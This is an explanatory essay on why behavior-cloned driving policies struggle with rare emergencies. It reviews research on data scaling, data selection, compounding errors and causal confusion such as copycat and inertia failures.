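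Liu and Feng consider objectives for which the gradients from ordinary frames average to zero. Each ordinary frame still pushes the parameters in some direction, and these pushes cancel out only over a very large number of frames. Emergencies supply the part of the gradient that does not cancel, but in a batch of typical size, the leftover noise from ordinary frames can hide it.

Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient. One averages the contributions of all frames. The other keeps only the contributions from rare events and sets the rest to zero. Both are correct on average, but the first is noisier. If rare events make up a fraction ρ of the data, and contributions are typically as large in ordinary frames as in rare ones, they show that the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. In the invented log, ρ is 1 in 100,000, so the variance would be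 at least 100,000 times as high. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of frames averaged, so the first estimate would need at least 100,000 times as many frames to be equally precise.

That factor does not transfer directly to behavior cloning, because the cloning loss gets useful information from an empty road, while an objective such as avoiding crashes may not. Until the policy has mastered ordinary driving, ordinary frames push it consistently toward better lane-keeping. Liu and Feng consider their assumption about the size of the contributions most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still mostly random, but this is also when ordinary frames have the strongest consistent effect on a cloned policy. Later, the 3-meter errors probably produce larger contributions than the 10-centimeter ones, which weakens the assumption. The general problem remains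 for cloning because ordinary frames outweigh the emergencies, whether their effect is random noise or a consistent push toward ordinary driving.

Liu and Feng first suggest training only on the rare events, although deciding what counts as one is difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also needs near-crashes in which a car escaped. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before the hazard appeared may be useless for learning about safety. Liu and Feng also note that work on recognizing rare kinds of images mostly deals with imbalances of around 100 to 1, while the imbalance for dangerous driving events can be around a million to 1.

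### Does more data help?

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and tested them on the NoCrash benchmark. Ten hours gave the best results on most tasks. The table shows the percentage of test drives that the policies completed after training on 10 and 100 hours.

| Test conditions | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h | Dense traffic, 10 h | Dense traffic, 100 h |
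|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town and weather from training | 83.3 | 87.3 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| New weather | 77.3 | 80.0 | 47.3 | 38.0 |
| New town | 49.7 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| New town and weather | 56.7 | 42.7 | 24.7 | 12.7 |

Training on 100 hours of data instead of 10 did not improve results in dense traffic under any of the four conditions. In the familiar town and weather, collisions with pedestrians ended 24.3% of dense-traffic drives with 10 hours of data and 22.3% with 100.

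The largest drops came in the new town with new weather, and they were due to more drives running out of time, not more collisions. In regular traffic there, the share of drives that ran out of time rose from 6% to 28%, while the share with pedestrian collisions fell from 6.7% to 2.0%. The policy often stopped and did not start again, a failure called the inertia problem, which has its own causes.

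Codevilla and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of variety in the training data. All of it came from one small simulated town, so extra hours mostly repeated common situations. The policies even reacted better to vehicles of common models and colors than to unusual ones.

The experiment gives limited evidence about larger logs. Results varied so much between training runs that the smaller differences in the table mean little. The policies in the table also started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Without pre-training, the largest dataset gave the best results on most tasks, but these were still worse than the results from 10 hours of data with pre-training, especially in dense traffic.

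Later studies used much more data, recorded on real roads. Zheng and colleagues, working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, collected about 4 million demonstrations, or more than 30,000 hours. The open-loop error fell steadily as they added data, by about 12% with each doubling according to their fitted curve. In closed-loop tests on 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings, the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly once training used between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that after that point, small differences in how closely a policy follows the expert's path have little effect on safety.

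Naumann and colleagues found a sharper difference between the two kinds of test. They trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Open-loop error was still falling slowly at 8,192 hours. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because their forecasting method tended to underestimate the data needed.

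The data were 91.8% lane-keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. With 8,192 hours of data, the average error three seconds ahead was 0.88 meters for lane-keeping and 1.54 meters for lane changes, and lane changes improved more slowly as the data grew. Adding side cameras to the policy reduced the error by 4 to 5% in lane changes and turns. The overall average hardly changed because most of the data was lane-keeping, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the cameras were not worth adding.

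In closed-loop simulation, Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove on a highway before it left the road. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometer, and neither a larger planning network nor altered training images helped. They attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. The test covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic, so it shows a limit on lane-keeping but doesn't directly measure how the car handles emergencies.

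The largest of these studies is more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, more than 50 times as much as Naumann and colleagues had, and report that closed-loop results also improved as they scaled up the models and the data. Their models used the positions and movements of road users already detected by Waymo's software, rather than camera images, and predicted the movements of eight road users together. Any of these differences could explain the continued gains.

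*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment between the two. Its cloned policies improved in closed-loop simulation as the number of training scenes grew, but the gains nearly leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

The studies all found that more data improves the imitation of recorded paths, but they differ on how long closed-loop driving keeps improving. Their general measures do not isolate evasive maneuvers. The 447,000 hours in the Waymo study covered 5.6 million miles. At the rate for ordinary drivers, that distance would include about 1,200 near-crashes, only about 29 of them at-fault conflicts with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo filtered its recordings for variety and employed trained drivers, so the real numbers could be higher or lower. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving models work best with far more data for their size than language models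 do, and they suspect this is partly because driving models must learn less common maneuvers.

### Does better-chosen data help?

Engineers can show the policy the important frames more often instead of collecting more data. In the invented log, if each emergency frame were repeated 21 times, learning the emergencies would reduce the training loss about as much as the extra centimeter of ordinary precision. With 1,000 repeats, it would reduce the loss almost 50 times as much as that centimeter.

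In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) started with more than 14,000 hours of real driving, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of scenes, the Waymo car was the only moving road user. In another quarter, other road users were moving but were not necessarily close enough to affect it.

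To find the difficult segments, they trained a network on simulations that Waymo already ran to test experimental versions of its driving software. The network predicts whether such software would cause a collision or a near miss in a given recorded segment. They then sorted the segments into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty and trained policies on different selections. The table gives the results on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments. A policy fails a segment if it collides, leaves the road or leaves the planned route.

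| Training data | Segments with a collision (%) | Segments with any failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.46 | 3.33 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 3.28 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 5.91 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 3.10 |
| 10%, shifting gradually toward hard segments | 1.25 | 2.92 |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. Choosing hard segments cut collisions by about 15%. On easy segments, though, the policy trained on only the hardest tenth did no better than the one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse, particularly at staying on the road and on the route. Starting with an even mix of segments and changing it gradually avoided most of that loss.

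Bronstein and colleagues combined behavior cloning with a method in which a second network learns to tell the policy's simulated driving from recorded driving, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. They left open how much their selection would help other methods. Their "difficult" segments are ones where software failed in simulation, so the recorded driver may have passed through many of them without braking hard. They also needed all 14,000 hours to find the hardest tenth.

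Repeating emergency scenes also makes the actions in them appear more common than they are. In the example of 100 pedestrians near a curb, showing the five braking scenes 19 times as often would make braking as common as carrying on. The policy would then brake for many pedestrians who did not intend to cross. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the loss on the repeated frames by the same factor, which restores the original weighting. Repetition with this correction reduces the noise that Liu and Feng describe, but precision in ordinary driving still counts 21 times as much as the emergencies.

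New examples help more than repeated ones, and a fairly small number can help. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two types of scene in which their policy performed badly, while keeping the total amount of training data constant. For merging from a side road onto a main road, they raised the number of demonstrations from 643 to 2,569, and the policy's error in those scenes fell by about a quarter. The added demonstrations made up about 0.1% of a training set of 2 million. Based on their curve for the data as a whole, reducing the average error by as much would take between four and five times as much driving. However, the result is open-loop, and a merge is an ordinary maneuver that had hundreds of examples to begin with.

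They also found that policies can combine skills learned in different settings. Policies trained without any scenes of easing around an obstacle on a highway still got better at this maneuver as their other training data grew, apparently by combining high-speed driving with low-speed passing of obstacles. This suggests that a policy might learn parts of an emergency response from ordinary driving, such as how pedestrians move or when the next lane is free. But easing around an obstacle is a gentle maneuver, and ordinary driving includes nothing like braking and steering close to the limits of the tires.

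In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues propose choosing data by giving each scene a score that adds up how dangerous it is, how uncertain the current policy is about it, and how different it is from the existing training data. Developers would need to rescore scenes as the policy improves, because it learns little from scenes it has mastered. A rare scene would not automatically score high. For example, a strange vehicle parked safely out of the way might score lower than a common but confusing junction.

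The choice of score determines which emergencies a search can find. Sonmez and colleagues added the recorded paths of surrounding vehicles to the training data, to get many more drivers to copy from the same recordings. They favored vehicles whose direction changed a lot, and report that their method with 10% of the original data performed about as well as the full dataset, with fewer collisions. In a test with 1,000 scenarios, a strong preference for such vehicles raised the collision score from 83.0 to 85.9, where higher is better, but lowered the score for staying on the drivable area from 92.5 to 83.0. Looking for changes of direction works well for finding turns, lane changes and swerves, but it misses hard braking in a straight line, which was the response in 73% of the near-crashes in SHRP 2.

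## Why does a small error take a cloned policy where no human drove?

Even a large, well-chosen set of recordings covers only situations that human drivers got into, and a cloned policy's errors can take the car into situations the recordings don't cover.

### How a car drifts out of the recorded situations

Suppose a policy is driving at 25 miles per hour in a lane 3.5 meters wide. The car is 1.9 meters wide, so it has 0.8 meters to spare on each side. The policy makes ten decisions per second, and one slightly wrong decision leaves the car pointing half a degree to the left. The car then drifts left by about 10 centimeters every second.

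A human driver would notice the drift and steer back after 10 or 20 centimeters. The logs therefore contain many small corrections, and the policy has probably learned them. But if it corrects a little too late or too weakly, the car drifts 40 centimeters. The logs contain few examples of this because drivers nearly always steered back sooner. The policy's predictions in these states hardly affect the training loss, so training has done little to make them accurate. Without any correction, the left wheels reach the lane line after about eight seconds.

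The few recordings of a car 60 centimeters from the middle of its lane may even teach the wrong response. Drivers are often that far out on purpose, to change lanes or pass a parked van, and the recorded action is to keep moving away from the middle.

A cloned policy's errors cause covariate shift. The correct action in each state stays the same, but the policy encounters states in different proportions than the human drivers did, including some that are missing from the logs. Each error takes the car somewhere less familiar, which makes the next error more likely.

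Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes this happening in a racing video game. A simple linear predictor learned from a person's driving to turn each screen image into a steering angle, but the resulting policy left the track three or four times per lap. The failures nearly disappeared when a teacher also supplied the correct steering for states that the policy itself had reached, so a linear predictor was good enough for the task. Overfitting was not the cause, because the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error, and more recordings didn't help.

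### From a small error rate to a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage such errors can do in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the exact condition. A drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a step spent outside the lane. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits.

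For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the bound follows in four steps:

1. Over T steps in the expert's states, the policy disagrees with the expert Tε times on average, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε.
2. Until the first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in the expert's states. The chance that the policy's own drive ever departs from the expert's is therefore also at most Tε.
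3. After the first disagreement, ε gives no information, because the car may be in states the expert never visits. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
4. Multiplying the chance of a departure by its greatest possible cost gives Tε × T = T²ε.

The policy's expected cost is therefore at most the expert's cost plus T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the policy would make only Tε of them. In a one-minute drive at ten decisions per second, T = 600. If the policy makes one wrong decision every 100 seconds, ε = 0.001. Tε is then 0.6 mistakes, while T²ε is 360, which is equivalent to 36 seconds of driving at the greatest possible cost.

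Few real systems would come near the limit of 360. To reach it, the policy would have to make all its errors at the first step, on 60% of drives, and then incur the full cost at every step until the end. If the errors were spread evenly and each one still ruined the rest of the drive, the expected cost would be about 149. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own prediction. Their formula for this example gives about 126 mistakes in 600 steps.

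A real car can usually recover from a steering error, so Bagnell suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can have effects. If that time is three seconds, or 30 steps, the bound for the minute falls from 360 to about 18. The original bound becomes useless for long drives because at 1,000 steps it equals 1,000, the highest possible cost.

The theorem defines ε as the error rate in the states that the expert visits. In restating the theorem, Spencer and colleagues mistakenly define ε over the states that the learned policy visits. With that definition, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. The quadratic bound is needed because logs can be used to measure only the error rate in the expert's states, and that rate can be low for a policy that fails badly elsewhere. If drivers are more than half a meter from the middle of the lane in one step out of a thousand, a policy that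 is wrong in exactly those states has an ε of only 0.001.

Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound, uTε, for a policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches when it drives. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

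### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data. The easy and middle cases described earlier are two of them.

In the easy regime, where the policy can represent the expert exactly, ε falls to zero, and T²ε with it.

In the middle regime, called "Goldilocks", the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the ratio between how often the policy is in a state and how often the expert was has a largest value, C. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. In the one-minute example with u = 1, a C of 10 gives a bound of 6, and a C of 600 gives 360, the same as the worst case. If a policy spends one step in 100 near the curb, where drivers spent one in 100,000, C is at least 1,000 and the bound is still 360.

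For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, then giving more weight to recorded frames from those places. If the policy is near the curb 50 times as often as the drivers were, each recorded frame near the curb counts 50 times. They prove that this reduces the cost to about uTε, plus a term for errors in estimating the weights. The method needs nothing more from the drivers, but it can only reweight frames they already recorded.

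In the hard regime, the policy can't match the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. The ratio is then infinite, and the quadratic growth is unavoidable unless the expert can respond to the states the policy reaches.

Spencer and colleagues don't discuss emergencies. With unlimited data, many emergencies would fall in the middle regime, since drivers do sometimes meet a child stepping into the road. But for most kinds of emergency, a real log probably has no frame to reweight. The policy would also cause some emergencies itself. A careful driver slows to 15 miles per hour beside a row of parked cars, so no recording of that driver shows what to do when a child runs out from between them and the car is going 25. For a developer with a finite log, rare emergencies are therefore mostly in the hard regime.

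### A better guarantee with log loss

The quadratic bound has two factors of T, one for the T chances to make a first mistake and one for the T steps that the mistake may spoil. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with log loss, described earlier for policies that output probabilities, can remove the first factor.

The log loss summed over a drive measures how probable the policy makes the whole recorded sequence of actions, so training favors policies that make complete drives likely. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a drive then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded drives, however long each drive is. This chance is the same in the expert's states as in the policy's own, for the reason given in the second step of the derivation, so they don't need to convert an error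 rate between the two.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the largest total reward a drive can earn. The length of the drive doesn't appear in the bound, but R grows with it if every step can gain or lose up to one point. Doubling the drive from one minute to two then doubles the bound, while under the older analysis the bound would quadruple.

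The guarantee requires that the candidate policies include the expert and that the policy use the same network at every step, as driving policies do. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method can do better in general, even one that asks the expert for corrections during training. They still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that depend on the problem.

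In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the cloned policy did about as well relative to the expert on long runs as on short ones. The expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the clone, so the clone could in principle match it exactly. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex policy, and the clone fell further short of the expert.

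Human drivers fit these conditions poorly, because two drivers, or one driver on two days, may respond differently to the same scene. With such a variable expert, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks more slowly as recordings are added, and halving it takes four times as many. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the drive's length. It grows only in proportion to the length if no single action can change the eventual outcome by much, which is roughly true of lane keeping but not of braking for a child.

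The policy usually can't represent the human driver exactly, because it doesn't have everything the driver saw and knew. If the best available policy disagrees with the driver at some fixed rate per step, cloning with a simple count of disagreements has a penalty that grows with T², where T is the number of steps in the drive, and in general this can't be improved. Log loss avoids this only under the stronger assumption that some available policy comes close to reproducing the distribution of the driver's whole drives.

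### Exponential error with continuous actions

Steering adds another difficulty because the angle can take any value in a range. A policy that predicts 2.01 degrees when the driver steered 2.00 has made a tiny error, but it has not matched the driver's action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert and still have zero probability of matching it exactly. Every step then counts as a disagreement, so ε is 1. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues remain true but no longer put a useful limit on the error.

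Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow exponentially even when the expert and the system are smooth and any disturbance to the system dies out by itself. In some such systems, the policy's error during execution is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the smallest error that training can achieve on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. H is the number of steps, so after 100 steps the factor 1.05^H is about 130. The result holds for any training method that uses only recordings, as long as the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state.

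A small error can grow because the recordings don't show how the system responds to a deviation. In a simplified one-dimensional version, x is the deviation from the expert's path. At each step the system multiplies x by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the policy adds a correction proportional to x. The expert stays at zero, so the recordings are the same for both signs. If the multiplier is 1.05, a correction of −1.05 times x removes the deviation in one step. If it is −1.05, the same correction multiplies the deviation by −2.1 at every step, so 1 centimeter becomes about 41 centimeters after five steps. No correction proportional to x shrinks the deviation for both signs.

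The simplified system is unstable by itself. For the stronger result, Simchowitz and colleagues link two dimensions so that the system settles when left alone, but copying the expert's recorded actions removes the link that kept it stable. When they simulated such a system, the cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than any of the trained policies.

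Policies that break one of the restrictions can avoid the problem. One way is *action chunking*, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking at the new state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the system is stable by itself, long enough chunks keep the error limited, however long the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also saw no exponential growth in error with chunking in their simulations. But chunking makes a car slower to respond. With chunks of eight actions at ten per second, the car could not respond to anything new for 0.8 seconds, during which it travels 9 meters at 25 miles per hour.

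Simchowitz and colleagues show that when a system may be unstable if left alone, there are cases in which no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential error, whatever form the policy takes. Plain behavior cloning works, with error that grows only moderately with the length of the run, if the expert's actions keep the system stable and the recorded states are spread widely and smoothly enough. Adding noise to the expert's actions can create such a spread.

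### Which assumptions fit driving

Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies when a policy can reproduce the expert's actions exactly, as it can when it chooses from a short list. It is compatible with the warning from Simchowitz and colleagues, which applies when the policy can only approximate those actions. A developer can move driving toward the exact case by rounding actions to a fixed list of small movements, as the Waymo design mentioned earlier does. But rounding leaves a small error at every step, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can compound exponentially too.

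Their worst case also requires that the recordings leave the system's response unknown, but recordings of ordinary lane keeping contain a good deal of information about it. Drivers wander a little to both sides and steer back, so the policy can learn from the logs that steering right moves the car right. A car pointing slightly the wrong way also drifts at a steady rate, which gives the policy time to correct it. The theorems prove that badly behaved systems exist, but they don't prove that a car in its lane is one of them. Lane keeping seems closer to steady drift with occasional failures, as in Bagnell's racing game, than to exponentially growing error.

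An emergency comes closer to the worst case. Careful drivers seldom brake or steer near the limits of the tires, so the logs contain little data on how the car behaves there, and even less on how a pedestrian reacts when a car swerves toward her. The recorded states are also tightly clustered, since a log may contain only one driver's response to a given emergency.

### Less time and less road

In an emergency, errors have little time to compound, but a single error can be enough to cause a crash. In the lane-keeping example, the policy made about 80 decisions before the wheels reached the line, and a good correction at almost any of them would have kept the car in its lane. Suppose a child steps out 15 meters ahead of the same car. Braking at 0.7 g from 25 miles per hour takes about 9 meters, which leaves 6 meters, or half a second, to start braking. The table shows the result for different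 delays, assuming the brakes work at full force immediately.

| Delay before braking | Starting at 25 mph | Starting at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | Stops 3.7 meters short | Hits at 7 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 0.3 meters short | Hits at 18 mph |
| 0.8 seconds | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 1.0 second | Hits at 19 mph | Hits at 28 mph |

At 25 miles per hour, the policy can brake up to five decisions late and still stop in time. But neighboring images look almost the same, so a policy that fails to respond to the first will probably fail to respond to the next few. After about the sixth late decision, even a perfect driver who took over could not stop in time. In Ross and colleagues' analysis, u is then large, and the smaller bound loses its advantage. Spencer and colleagues make the same point about problems with "hard branches" between good and bad outcomes, where acting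 correctly after the first mistake no longer helps.

Steering around the child requires space as well as time. The car has 0.8 meters to spare on each side, so a 2-meter swerve takes it into the next lane or onto the sidewalk. The policy must then straighten the car and bring it back from an angle and a position that rarely occur in ordinary driving.

Earlier drift reduces the margin further, because the policy may reach the emergency at a different speed or position than a human driver would have. If it is going 30 miles per hour where human drivers went 25, stopping takes 13 of the 15 meters, and it can brake only one decision late, instead of five, and still stop in time. If it has also drifted half a meter toward the parked cars, the child appears later and closer to the car's path.

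## Why does a cloned policy copy its own recent motion instead of reacting?

In driving logs, what a driver was doing a moment earlier is usually the best predictor of what they do next. A policy that relies on this pattern matches the recordings well, but on the road it keeps doing whatever it is already doing. This is a case of causal confusion, because the earlier action correlates with the next one but doesn't cause it. The policy can therefore fail in an emergency even if it hasn't drifted into an unfamiliar situation.

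### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Two policies learn from the same recordings, but one policy's images have the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the policy with the full view fails because it has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes. The policy with the masked view had to rely on another cue, and it brakes for pedestrians.

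Such a cue does no harm in most uses of supervised learning, because it goes with the right answer in use just as it did in training. But when a policy drives, its own actions decide whether the light is on, so the light no longer reliably goes with the right action.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, two policies with the same network design learned from the same demonstrations, but one of them also received the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

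The extra information was accurate, and both policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Yet the policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

The same pattern appears in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, one with the car's past path and one without.

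| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so that difference is uncertain, but every driving measure points the same way.

Analyzing the recordings more carefully may not identify the real causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tried this for MountainCar by measuring how much information each input gives about the expert's action. The previous action gave 0.65 bits, more than one of the two real causes (0.38) and nearly as much as the other (0.71). Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, so someone using a standard method of causal analysis would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. This happens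 because the car's current state follows almost entirely from its previous one. De Haan and colleagues expect the same difficulty in most realistic tasks.

Their remedy is to test by experiment which inputs the expert responds to. They train a single network while randomly hiding some of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden, so that each selection of inputs can be treated as a hypothesis. Their version of Pong has 30 inputs, which gives about a billion selections, too many to test them all. They therefore run the policy with some of them, record the total reward of each run, and estimate how much each input contributes.

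On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct inputs within tens of runs. On Pong and UpNDown, it recovered all the performance lost to the extra number, and on Enduro it helped considerably. A second version, which queries the expert for actions in the states where the hypotheses disagree most, worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only on these simple tasks. It would also be harder to apply to emergencies, because a run without a hazard gives the same reward whether or not the policy would respond to pedestrians. Hazards are too rare in ordinary driving to wait for, so engineers would have to stage them, which they could do safely only in a simulator.

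### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identify the previous action as the misleading cue in many reported cases. They expect it to mislead the policy when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Both conditions hold in driving. One camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers may also give the policy several past images, which reveal how its own car has been moving.

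Researchers looked for copying in six simulated robots. Each policy received the robot's joint positions at the last two moments, and the researchers used a separate network to predict the policy's next action from its previous nine. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about 8 times smaller for the cloned policy's actions than for the expert's, and for a humanoid robot it was 38 times smaller. Cloned policies with especially predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating its earlier movement instead of bending, and some running robots never started to move.

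In five of the six tasks, the policies did better with two moments than with one, so removing the history is not a good solution. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to infer the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalize the policy when the network succeeds. Because the previous and next actions have much in common, erasing everything about the previous one would also erase what the policy needs. So they also give the second network the correct next action, which limits the penalty to information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already contain.

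The full method raised the hopping robot's score from 293 to 1,086, against the expert's 1,780, and the walking robot's from 592 to 1,296, against the expert's 2,428. The humanoid's score rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert scored 4,963. A simpler version with only the second network more than doubled the hopping score, although its error on held-out expert actions was about ten times higher. Choosing between these policies by held-out error would have selected the lower-scoring one.

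None of these tasks involved driving, and Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant when policies learned from images.

### The first frame of an evasive maneuver

Suppose a simplified driving log has 10,000 frames, recorded at ten per second, each labeled "brake" or "don't brake", and the label changes in 100 of them. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in those 100 frames, so it is 99% accurate, and it would do equally well on held-out recordings with the same share of changes. A policy that judges only from the road ahead, but brakes slightly too early or too late, might be wrong in 3% of frames, which is three times the error.

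On the recordings, a policy that copies the last action seems to brake just one frame (0.1 seconds) late, because it copies the human driver's braking. On the road, the last action is the policy's own, so if the car sets off without braking, the policy repeats "don't brake" in every frame until the car hits something.

The same thing happens within a single emergency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver reacts after one second, then brakes for four. At 10 frames per second, the recording has 10 frames labeled "don't brake" and 40 labeled "brake".

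| Rule | Correct frames out of 50 | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 49 | Never brakes |
| Brake whenever a pedestrian is in the way | 40 | Brakes at once |

The useless copying rule scores 98% and the safe rule 80%, so copying would still score higher on a log of only emergencies. A policy could get all 50 frames right by also learning to start braking one second after a pedestrian appears, but that is only one more frame than copying gets right.

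In the frame where the driver starts to brake, the car's recent motion doesn't yet show any braking. In every later frame the car is already slowing down, so the policy can predict the braking from recent motion. The logs contain thousands of ordinary stops, and so thousands of these first frames, and starting an ordinary stop slightly late does little harm. But a log with eight near-crashes has only about eight first frames of evasive maneuvers, each in a different scene.

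Training pushes a policy harder to use information about the road when the policy must predict a longer path. If the path covers one second, predicting that the car will continue at its current speed is wrong to some degree in about ten frames before and at the start of braking, instead of in one. This raises the training loss from copying, but the policy may still learn to copy.

### The car that stays stopped

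Codevilla and colleagues measured a form of causal confusion called the inertia problem in simulated driving. When a car in the logs is stopped, for example at a red light, it is almost certain to be stopped in the next frame too. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so once the car stops, it may never start again. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car made no attempt to accelerate for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

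These failures became more common with more training data. The clearest case is the empty town in the NoCrash tests, where the policy has no traffic to wait for. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its drives and ran out of time in 4%. After 100 hours of training, it completed 55% and ran out of time in 42%. It also crossed 78% of the red lights there, which suggests that it wasn't running out of time because it was waiting at lights.

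In the same town under familiar weather, however, the share of drives that ran out of time fell from 13% to 8% with more data.

The policy needs the car's speed as an input to learn when to brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept that input and also trained the network to predict speed from the image. They did this so that it would pick up visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. With 10 hours of data, this raised the share of completed drives in an unfamiliar town from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It did not eliminate the problem, since the policy that ran out of time in 42% of drives was also trained this way.

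The habit of copying recent motion is easy to notice in a stopped car, because the car doesn't start and the drive times out. It is harder to detect in a moving car, because continuing at 25 miles per hour is right nearly all the time, and the habit shows only when the car should have braked.

The training data may not determine which habit a policy learns. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random training seed. One tended to accelerate harder and hit other vehicles more often, while the other often stopped when there was no danger.

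### Hiding the past path

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) dealt with copying in a policy that drove a real Waymo car. Its input is a set of top-down images of the scene, one of which shows the car's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. Bansal et al. warn that a policy can "cheat" by extending this trail. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, and then it would never stop when it drives by itself.

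One remedy is to hide the trail of the car's past positions in a random half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. The policy then has to predict the driver's next movements from the rest of the scene. But the trail is also the policy's main source of information about the car's speed. In one example with the trail hidden, the policy was very unsure how far ahead the car would be at the next step.

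Bansal and colleagues tested what the final policy responded to by removing one thing at a time from simulated scenes. They ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the sign and the stopped vehicle, not simply continuing its earlier motion.

The tests can't show how much hiding the trail helped, because every version of the policy had it hidden in half of its training examples. The final version had also learned from artificial perturbations and from penalties for collisions. The tests involved signs and stopped vehicles, which are common in city driving, and neither included a sudden hazard.

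Even with the trail hidden in half of the examples, the network can detect when it is visible, so it could in principle learn to extend the trail in those cases and use the scene only when the trail is hidden. The stop-sign results suggest that this didn't happen at stop signs.

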